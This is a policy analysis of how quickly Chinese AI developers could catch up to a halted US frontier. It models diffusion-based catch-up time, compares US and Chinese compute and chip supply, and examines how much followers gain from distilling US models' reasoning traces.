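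In both years, a striking release and its place on a leaderboard changed experts' estimates most. Outsiders could learn more from V3 than from R1 about what DeepSeek could do by itself, but V3 had already been public for a month when R1 set off a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price. Amodei suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 did not. The visible reasoning made R1 interesting to use, but it has no bearing on how many months behind DeepSeek was.

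Evidence that took longer to arrive had much less influence. In May 2026 Amodei had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set that remark beside K3's arrival ten weeks later, as if the model had refuted it. The British and American testing institutes published their hacking results on July 23, five days after Fedasiuk's report, and these showed that K3 was still a long way behind in the one area Amodei had been talking about. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, while the best US models completed 28.5. K3 also failed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in all 41 tasks built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. NIST reported that the best US models succeeded in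 an average of 20.

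## From a lag to a catch-up time

Forecasting a catch-up time from a lag of five to eight months requires an assumption about how the follower's progress would change once the leader stopped. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* states that assumption as an equation, so readers can see how much of the forecast comes from measurement and how much from the assumption.

### Gan's equation

Let $G$ be the capability gap between leader and follower, and $G_0$ its size on the day of the halt. In the model the follower's speed is

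$$a+\delta G$$

where $a$ is the follower's own research, in points a month, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a follower 12 points behind gains 1.2 points a month from the leader's work, and a follower 3 points behind gains 0.3. The idea is that a developer far behind has more left to copy.

Once the leader halts, only the follower moves, so the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

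$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-(a+\delta G)$$

The quantity $G+a/\delta$ therefore decays exponentially at rate $\delta$, which gives

$$G(t)=\left(G_0+\frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t}-\frac{a}{\delta}$$

The follower catches up when $G$ reaches zero, which happens when $e^{\delta t}=1+\delta G_0/a$. Write $u=\delta G_0/a$ for the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day of the halt. The catch-up time is then

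$$T=\frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

To compare this with the lag, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt, so that both sides were moving at $a+\delta G_0$. The leader needed $G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$ months to cross the gap at that speed, and this is the lag $L$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{T}{L}=\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

The ratio depends only on $u$, but it is easier to interpret using $s=u/(1+u)$, the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion before the halt. The right-hand side then becomes $-\ln(1-s)/s$. With no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and the catch-up time equals the lag. The ratio is 1.39 at a share of 50%, 1.85 at 75% and 2.56 at 90%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 100%.

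### Why a stopped leader stays ahead for longer than its lag

The lag reflects how fast the follower moved while the leader was still producing new things to copy. After a halt, the follower has less left to copy each month, and near the end of the catch-up it has to rely almost entirely on its own research.

Take the example of a 12-point gap and a follower that was gaining 2 points a month, so that the lag is 6 months, and suppose that the catch-up time is 12 months. The ratio is 2, which requires $u$ to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplied 3.9/4.9 of the follower's progress, or about 80%. Own research supplied the other 0.4 points a month, and $\delta$ is 0.133. After the halt the gap closes like this:

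| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Follower's speed (points a month) | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 70% |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 55% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the year and the rest in the second half. Epoch AI's US–China comparison treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Under that rule, the follower in this example would match the stopped frontier after 9.9 months instead of 12.

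### The 12 months is an input

The 12-month catch-up time is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, published without a calculation, and not a result of the model. Gan worked backwards from it to the amount of diffusion it implies. The answer depends heavily on where the true lag lies in the project's range of four to eight months:

| Lag | Catch-up time (assumed) | Ratio | $u$ | Share of progress from diffusion |
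|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

So the formula does not support the one-year estimate, but it does show what the estimate implies about how much of their progress Chinese developers make on their own. With a four-month lag, a year is plausible only if that share is just 6% or so, while with an eight-month lag it could be over 40%.

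The calculation can also turn an assumption about diffusion into a forecast. With a six-month lag, the expected catch-up time is about 7 months if diffusion supplies a quarter of the follower's progress, a little over 8 months if it supplies half, and about 15 months if it supplies nine tenths. Uncertainty about this share affects the forecast more than an error of a month or two in the lag.

### The full model and what changes its answer

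The formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's main calculations, which start when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, that research speeds up for two reasons. The follower's compute doubles every six months, and since it takes four times the compute to double the speed of research, that alone doubles the speed every year. Better models also make research more productive, up to tenfold by the time AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

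Gan then chose $a$ and $\delta$ so that this model also gives a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months. With these values, diffusion adds progress equal to 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, close to the simple formula's answer.

The fit also implies that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the speed the leader would manage at the same capability and date. Under the model's square-root rule, the leader could reach that speed with 1.7% of its compute. That share is low for developers that stay within months of the frontier, and outsiders can compare it with estimates of Chinese laboratories' actual compute.

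Gan also considered followers that do more of their own research. All start six months behind. The figures in the compute column below come from applying the square-root rule to Gan's research speeds, assuming both sides use their chips equally well.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research, relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
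| 81% (baseline) | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | about 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | about 18% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the follower has all of the leader's compute and needs no diffusion. It catches up in less than its six-month lag because the leader made the same progress with the smaller stock of chips it had six months earlier. This follower must have acquired its compute very recently, or it would not still be six months behind. The first four rows describe followers that were keeping pace with the leader, and are a more useful guide to a halt in the near future.

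Cutting diffusion to a follower lengthens its forecast catch-up time, while learning that it relied less on diffusion than people thought shortens it. If Gan halves the baseline follower's diffusion rate and leaves the follower's own research unchanged, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. But if new evidence showed that a follower owes half as much to diffusion as people thought, the forecast should fall to 7.6 months, because the follower must have made the rest of its observed progress by itself. Both results hold in the model, and people arguing about copying can easily confuse them.

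Chip restrictions instead slow the follower's own research. Slowing that research by a quarter gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months, and halving the growth rate of the follower's research capacity gives 13.3 months. Gan shows that, for small changes in the simple formula, a given percentage cut in own research adds time in proportion to the lag, while the same cut in diffusion adds time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lag. With a 6-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the two effects are equal, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the lag were shorter and the catch-up time the same, cutting diffusion would add more time than cutting own research.

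The figures of 14.9, 13.5 and 13.3 months come from the accelerating model. The simple formula gives 16.3 months if diffusion is halved and 13.8 if the follower's own research is slower. The formula overstates the delay because it leaves out the growth in the follower's research during the catch-up.

The catch-up time also depends on when the follower starts. If both countries pause while their compute keeps growing, and the follower later resumes in secret, it faces the same capability gap as on the first day but has more chips to close it with. Gan's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 if the follower resumes after 12 months and 5.7 if it resumes after 24. The last figure barely changes, to 5.8 months, if the leader would take 36 months instead of 18 to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

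### When a slower leader keeps its lead

If the leader keeps advancing at a speed $\nu$ instead of halting, the gap changes by $\nu-a-\delta G$ each month. It settles where those terms balance, at

$$G^*=\frac{\nu-a}{\delta}$$

The leader therefore keeps its lead if $\nu\geq a$. At any lower speed, the balance point lies below zero, and the follower eventually passes the leader.

In the 12-point example, $a$ is 0.4 points a month, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its former speed without ever losing first place. But its lead would shrink. At half speed, 1 point a month, the gap would fall from 12 points towards 4.5. If the leader then had to halt, the follower would catch up in 6.8 months instead of 12. In general, a long slowdown to speed $\nu$ leaves a catch-up time of $\ln(\nu/a)/\delta$, so each halving of speed shortens the catch-up time by about five months.

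In the accelerating model, the same condition sets a minimum share of compute that the leader must spend on capability research. If the two sides' research capacity grows at the same rate, that minimum is 0.86%, compared with the 50% it spends at full speed. A leader that spent 0.5% on capability research and 25% on safety would fall behind after about 20 months. Spending 5% on capability research would keep it ahead, and the catch-up time would never fall below 4.5 months.

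The 0.86% minimum looks generous only because the baseline follower's own research is so slow. The minimum rises with the square of that speed, so it would be nearly 9% for the follower in the table that gets 41% of its progress from diffusion.

### How well the evidence supports the diffusion term

Nobody has directly measured the diffusion share, $\delta$. Gan describes it as implied by the model and says the calibration illustrates a scenario.

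The closest thing to a test is *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), a study of Arena's vote-based ratings for 12 developers in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. The researchers looked at 106 occasions when a new model replaced a developer's top-rated one, and compared the improvement in each category with the developer's previous gap to its best competitor. An extra 10 points of gap was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement. Random error in the ratings could produce a similar pattern, but they estimated it would account for only about 1 to 1.4 of those 4.8 points.

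This is weaker support for Gan's equation than it first appears. A developer can have a large gap because its own model is weak or a competitor's is strong, and diffusion should help it in both cases. When Raman and colleagues separated the two, a stronger competitor did not predict a stronger new model. The estimated effect was −0.078 points for each extra point of competitor strength, with a standard error of 0.116. At Gan's fitted diffusion rate, a follower that took three months to replace its model should have gained about 0.27 points for each extra point, well above the upper end of the estimate's 95% interval (0.15).

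The paper suggests diminishing returns as a possible explanation. Developers would improve fastest where they are weakest because the easy gains are still available there. If that were the whole explanation, the follower's progress would not depend on the leader's, so a halt would not change the follower's pace, and the catch-up time would be close to the lag.

The study is limited evidence. Its method removes any improvement that all developers shared in a given quarter, so it would miss a US discovery that made everyone's models better at everything. Its sample also mixes leaders with followers, and Arena votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks. Still, the only data directly about the diffusion term don't support it, and they are evidence against a share as high as 80%.

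A halt could also change $\delta$. Gan holds it constant but acknowledges that publication affects how quickly knowledge spreads. Laboratories that stopped work might also stop publishing, close access to their best models, or improve their security. In the extreme case, diffusion would end on the day of the halt, leaving the baseline follower with only its own research. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 29.5 months, and Gan's formula for an accelerating follower without diffusion gives about 20 months.

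Other changes would help the follower. Researchers at a halted laboratory might take jobs elsewhere, and followers would have more time to study published papers and released models. Diffusion also may not fade as the equation assumes. If the follower's capacity to absorb new methods limits copying, copying could continue at its old rate until nothing was left to copy, and the follower would catch up in six months, the same as its lag. The extra time comes from making the diffusion term proportional to the gap, an assumption Gan does not test against alternatives.

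### What a single capability number leaves out

The model gives each side one level of capability, so the follower matches the leader in everything on the same day. Suppose instead that a follower is 3 months behind in programming and 9 months behind in hacking, and that catching up takes twice as long as the lag. It would match the stopped frontier in programming after 6 months and in hacking after 18. A single index would average the two and give a catch-up time of about a year, so anyone using it to judge the risk of cyberattacks would expect the follower to match the frontier in hacking about 6 months too early.

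Differences of this kind can last. Raman and colleagues adjusted the Arena ratings for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either better than expected in every quarter or worse than expected in every quarter. Anthropic's models, for example, were consistently weaker than expected in English, and Cohere's were consistently stronger in creative writing.

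The choice of scale matters even for a single skill. As long as two scales rank models in the same order, the follower draws level with the stopped frontier on the same day on both. But a follower that moves at a constant speed on one scale may speed up or slow down on the other, and diffusion cannot be proportional to the gap on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as

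$$C=k\log F+b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the gain from extra compute for models with the same training recipe, and the rise in $b$ over time measures algorithmic progress. On this scale, compute that grows by a fixed percentage each month adds a fixed number of points, which fits the constant speed in Gan's simple formula. Gan's own capability index behaves differently. At full speed the leader takes about 15 months to cover its first half and only 3 to cover the second.

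### Other models of leader and follower

Gan's follower advances both by copying and by its own work. Other models keep only one of the two.

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes a country that cannot or will not build its own AI and imports it instead, for instance by using a foreign language model through a website. The country's technology approaches the world frontier at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, with no term for the country's own research. This is Gan's equation with $a=0$. If the world frontier stopped, the country would keep getting closer but never reach it, so the catch-up time would be infinite. A follower needs at least some research of its own to finish catching up.

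At the other extreme are models in which followers advance because AI becomes cheaper to build, regardless of the size of the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better chips and algorithms. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spender reaches a new capability first and has moved further ahead by the time others can afford it. A halt would keep the leader where it is, while the access effect would continue to help everyone else advance.

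Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that each year hardware delivers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective, and the leaders increase their spending 3.57-fold. The effective compute of a developer with a fixed budget therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and a leader's grows 14-fold.

If a leader whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year halts, a follower six months behind must increase its own effective compute 3.7-fold to catch up. At those rates, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would achieve this in 11.6 months if the follower's budget stayed fixed from the day of the halt. This almost matches the AI Futures Project's figure of one year, without assuming any copying that depends on the size of the gap. A follower that kept raising its spending as fast as the leaders had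 would need only 6 months.

The agreement with 12 months is partly luck, because it depends on growth rates from older data and on algorithms continuing to improve at the same rate for everyone. US laboratories presumably produce many of those improvements. If the halt cut the yearly gain from algorithms from 2.8-fold to 1.7-fold, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, catching up would take about 19 months. With no algorithmic progress, it would take nearly four years. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model holds for newer training methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data.

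Their main conclusion is that developers with small budgets will end up close to the leaders even if the leaders never stop, because each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, showed that this depends on the measure. If a score has a maximum, as a percentage of correct answers does, the gap always shrinks to nothing in the end. If it has no maximum, the gap lasts unless the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For example, a cheap model will eventually get one-hour programming tasks right about as often as the best model, but the best model will still be able to handle longer tasks.

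This matters more for a slowdown than for a halt, because a leader that slows may appear to have lost its advantage on a test with a maximum score while keeping it on harder work. If the leader stops completely, it will lose both advantages on the same day.

Gan's model and the efficiency model can both produce a catch-up time of about a year, but they predict different monthly progress. In the 12-point example, Gan's follower slows gradually, from 2 points a month to 0.9 after six months and 0.6 after nine. In the efficiency model, a follower with a fixed budget and steadily improving efficiency would drop at once to about 1 point a month and stay there. If it kept raising its spending, it would not slow down. Two or three new models from the follower in the first nine months of a halt might be enough to distinguish between these paths, but an uncertainty of two or three points in each score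 could hide the difference.

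## How much compute and efficiency a follower has

By most estimates, the United States has five to seven times as much AI compute as China. The time a Chinese follower would need to make up for that deficit depends on the deficit's exact size and on how fast the follower improves its stock of chips and its methods.

### What developers use compute for

A laboratory uses only a small part of its research compute to train the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also took a small share of research compute spending at two Chinese companies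 that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, with 12% at Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and 23% at MiniMax.

Experiments take so much compute because researchers often have to test an idea at large scale to know whether it works there. More researchers therefore cannot fully make up for fewer chips. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project describes an extreme case from its own modelling, in which AI gives a laboratory 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, but no more chips, and research speeds up only 25-fold. If the same relationship held for smaller increases, four times the talent would nearly double the speed of research, so the project goes too far in concluding that two to four times as much talent as the United States would barely help China. But it also doubts that China has such an advantage, because US companies recruit from all over the world.

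OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the rest for research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A follower with the same split could double its research compute by stopping service to its customers, but it could do this only once and would lose their revenue.

### The size of the deficit

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

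Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide. About a million of those are in foreign data centres, and another 450,000 were smuggled in. Without the rented and smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's figure would be about 7%.

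| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute located in the country, since 2022 | 72% of the world total | about 10% | 7 |
| The same, adding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | about 14.4 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 5 (3–8) |
| One very large data centre, November 2026 | Colossus 2, about 1.2 million | Huawei's Horinger site, 81,000 | 14 |
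| Research compute spending, 2024–25 | OpenAI, $5 billion | Zhipu, $216 million | 23 |
| | | MiniMax, $141 million | 35 |

The ratio of US to Chinese compute has changed little. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of the world's compute at 77% and China's at 12%, or just over six to one.

The data-centre comparison may exaggerate the deficit, because Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre in the world, while Horinger may not be the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. But Epoch AI also found that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

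The research figures compare OpenAI with two of the smaller Chinese laboratories, because Alibaba and ByteDance don't publish such figures. The Chinese figures run into 2025, when OpenAI was spending more than in 2024, so the gap over the same months was wider than the table shows. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

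H100-equivalents also overstate the performance of Chinese chips, because they are based on specified speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for those chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so developers get less performance than the specifications indicate.

### Pooling chips

No developer trains a model on every chip in its country. The AI Futures Project used this fact to explain how China could stay three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute.

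The project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15%, and everyone else 10%. But the American chips were split among many companies. Google, which probably had the most compute, held about 15% of the world total and did not use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the project's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and soon has two thirds of them, or 10% of the world total, in a single national effort. The United States does not pool its chips, and its leading company has 15 to 20% of the world total. The American advantage in chips is therefore five to one between the countries, but two to one or less between their leading AI projects.

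On the newer counts, pooling chips would have given China about as much compute as the leading US laboratory was using at the end of 2025. Two thirds of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 1.9 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million then (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million). Without the chips rented abroad, which Beijing would find harder to commandeer, the pool would be about 1.2 million, roughly what Anthropic had.

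That parity would not have lasted if the US laboratories had not paused. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold in 2025. Another year at that rate would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents. If China's compute grew 2.5-fold over the same period, two thirds of it would be 4.7 million, and OpenAI would have 1.5 times as much.

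After a halt, the leader's further chip purchases would no longer matter, because the follower would only have to match an existing model. Pooling chips would then help a laboratory like DeepSeek far more than a year of chip production, since it could raise the laboratory's share of the world's chips from 1% to several times that. But chips of different makes in different cities would deliver less than their combined capacity, because large training runs need fast connections and chips sit idle while they wait for data. Chinese laboratories were also still training rival models in 2026, so a national project remains only a possibility.

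### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly rate. If a result that took 100 units of compute last year takes 33 this year, efficiency has tripled.

The usual figure for algorithmic efficiency comes from Epoch AI's research on language models, which found that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months, according to the reference wiki *Compute & Hardware*. That is 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. CNAS, a Washington think tank, calculated that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Removing the 1.4-fold yearly hardware gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume leaves about 2.8-fold for algorithms, which matches Epoch's estimate, though the two may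 not be independent.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that some new methods help large developers more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed tenfold at the leader's scale, and this saving halves whenever the run is ten times smaller. A follower whose runs are an eighth as large would then get only a 5.3-fold saving. It would gain the rest as its runs grew, but applying a single rate measured at the frontier to every developer would overstate the follower's gains in the meantime.

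Followers may also find fewer methods of their own. Epoch AI expects laboratories with little compute to innovate, if anything, more slowly than the leaders. OpenAI and Google developed the most important advances (transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models), and they can spend more on experiments and researchers. Laboratories short of compute do have more reason to try risky ideas that save it, and DeepSeek has found several good ones.

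Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute gives a rough estimate of this handicap. If the leader's research alone would raise efficiency threefold a year, a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute would raise it about 1.5-fold.

### A worked example

Suppose that a follower has one eighth of the compute behind the stopped frontier. Its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of its methods grows threefold. The product of the two, its effective compute, therefore grows 7.5-fold a year. It draws level after $t$ years, when $7.5^t=8$, so

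$$t=\frac{\ln 8}{\ln 7.5}\approx 1.03$$

or about 12 months. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 3.75-fold and the follower needs about 19 months. With no efficiency gains at all it needs 27.

The starting ratio matters less than it may seem, because its effect is logarithmic. The table keeps compute growth at 2.5-fold a year.

| Follower's starting share of the compute | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year |
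|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1/5 | 10 months | 15 months |
| 1/8 | 12 months | 19 months |
| 1/14 | 16 months | 24 months |
| 1/30 | 20 months | 31 months |

A follower with a thirtieth of the compute needs only about 1.6 times as long to overtake the paused frontier as one with an eighth. Halving the growth rate of efficiency from 3 to 1.5 makes almost as much difference.

The formula's results are similar to published estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. For the same advantage, the formula gives 14 months with fast efficiency gains and 21 with slow ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter export controls, cites an estimate that these would raise the US compute advantage to about 11 to one. With that advantage, the formula gives a lead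 of 14 to 22 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure.

The measured lag suggests that one eighth is a pessimistic starting point. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grew twelvefold. A follower five to eight months behind would then have between a fifth and a third of the leader's effective compute, and would catch up in six to ten months. Chinese models are evidently better than their developers' chip counts would predict, whether because of pooling within companies, good methods or help from US models. After a halt, a follower would keep these gains but might not keep improving at the same rate.

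### Chip supply, in months

In the main example, doubling the follower's compute on the day of the halt would save about four months. With slow efficiency gains, it would save six. These figures allow a rough comparison of the sources of Chinese compute.

The assumed growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is close to the rate for the whole world, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* put at 2.6-fold in November 2026. China's compute may grow more slowly. ChinaTalk's figures imply that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025, so growth of 2.5-fold would require another 2.7 million in a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026. Smugglers would add about 480,000 if they kept up their 2025 pace, and smaller Chinese chipmakers perhaps 100,000. Together, these additions would amount to growth of about 1.8-fold, which would lengthen the catch-up time in the example from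 12 months to 15, or from 19 to 25 with slow efficiency gains.

**Huawei and SMIC.** Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is nearly half of the compute China had at the start of the year. It is less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will ship in 2026, but a follower does not have to keep up with Nvidia if the frontier has stopped. The main obstacle to making more is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, has spare capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei could get millions of processors from at most 20,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. More memory, whether made in China or smuggled in, would therefore speed up a Chinese follower more than new processor factories would.

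**Permitted sales.** The largest possible change is a US decision to sell more chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million H200s, a newer Nvidia chip with about the same peak speed as the H100. That would roughly double the compute available to Chinese companies and shorten the catch-up time by about four months. The US licensed some H200 sales in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that Nvidia had not shipped any. US rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government had told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Either government could end that stalemate during a halt. Start-ups might still be unable to afford the chips, since Chan told Congress that both limited capital and export controls hold them back.

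**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. Better enforcement during a halt would not remove those chips. If smuggling would otherwise continue at 2025's volume, stopping all of it would cut the growth rate in the example from 2.5-fold to about 2.25-fold and delay the follower by less than a month. Enforcement before a halt would cause a longer delay, because the follower would start with fewer chips.

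**Rented foreign data centres** are the only large source of compute that the United States might be able to cut off at once. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, and a bill to change that passed the House in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by May. If Chinese companies lost all the foreign compute that ChinaTalk counts, their total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, adding almost three months. The range for foreign compute is 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large training runs, because of delays over long distances. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia, which suggests cutting off this access would hurt some of the strongest followers.

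### Data, failed runs and borrowed efficiency

A follower that has caught up in effective compute still has to train a model, and Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a training run. If the follower waited until it had enough chips before starting, the 12 months would become 15, and a failed run could add another three.

Knowing the leader's results could save a follower the most on failures and experiments. OpenAI spent nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs, and a follower that knew which ideas had worked could skip much of that. Denain and Wu looked for signs that Chinese companies do so. MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs, which fits the idea, but that share drops from 23% to about 12% without the company's video models, and Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but MiniMax and Zhipu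 were still spending a great deal on trial and error.

The formula does not include data. Reinforcement learning needs large collections of practice tasks with reliable feedback. Epoch AI expects that labs with little compute will have to build these tasks and do much of the training themselves, even if they also learn from a stronger model's outputs. More chips would help generate synthetic data, but a follower could have enough compute and still lack good tasks in a field such as biology.

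The least certain input is the threefold growth in efficiency, because part of it is diffusion from the leaders. The AI Futures Project expects a slower US frontier to leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil. This effect would be delayed because followers would first use what the leaders had already discovered. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. If a follower with one eighth of the compute had enough borrowed ideas to keep its efficiency growing threefold a year for six months, and growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would catch up after about 16 months.

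## How far followers depend on copying frontier models' outputs

Distillation draws more complaints from US companies and officials than any other channel of diffusion. Chinese laboratories do train on the outputs of US models on a large scale, and this probably puts them some months ahead of where they would otherwise be. The evidence does not show that distillation is the core of their work.

### From questions to training data

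In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described distillation as training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible output. Companies do not show customers those probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI therefore describes distillation from a rival's model as a kind of synthetic data, in which the student learns from text the teacher wrote.

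The developer first sends the teacher many questions or tasks, chosen for the skill it wants. It stores the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning traces, which are the steps a reasoning model writes out before answering. It then discards the bad ones. In one experiment, *Watermark Basins* (2026) kept a trace only if it was complete, did not keep repeating itself, and ended in an answer that matched the known solution. Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the remaining text piece by piece, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

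Developers also use stronger models to invent practice tasks, clean up other training data, and grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Some attempts, such as sums, are easy to check, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still does everything it used to after the student has rewritten it in another language.

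### What a student learns, and what it doesn't

A model can learn far more from reasoning traces than from answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% when the training data included reasoning traces from a Gemini, Claude or GPT model.

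The same traces helped much less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on answers alone raised the student's score from 1% to 11%, and training on traces raised it only to between 12% and 16%. This is probably because the student could already do most of the arithmetic in the easy problems and only had to learn to set out the steps, but lacked the skill to solve the hard ones.

How much a student model gains also depends on its existing abilities and the style of the traces. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B reached 15% on MATH after training on traces, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, half its size, reached 44%. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that students scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher when trained on traces in a style familiar to them than on the teacher's own traces, with the same questions and answers.

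Broad knowledge is harder to pass on, especially to small models. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, with these results, as collected by Epoch AI:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
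| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student came within 5 points of R1 on MATH but fell 22 points short on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. (The MATH results may understate how far the students trail R1, since R1 was already close to the maximum score.) Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse than the full versions on tests of factual recall.

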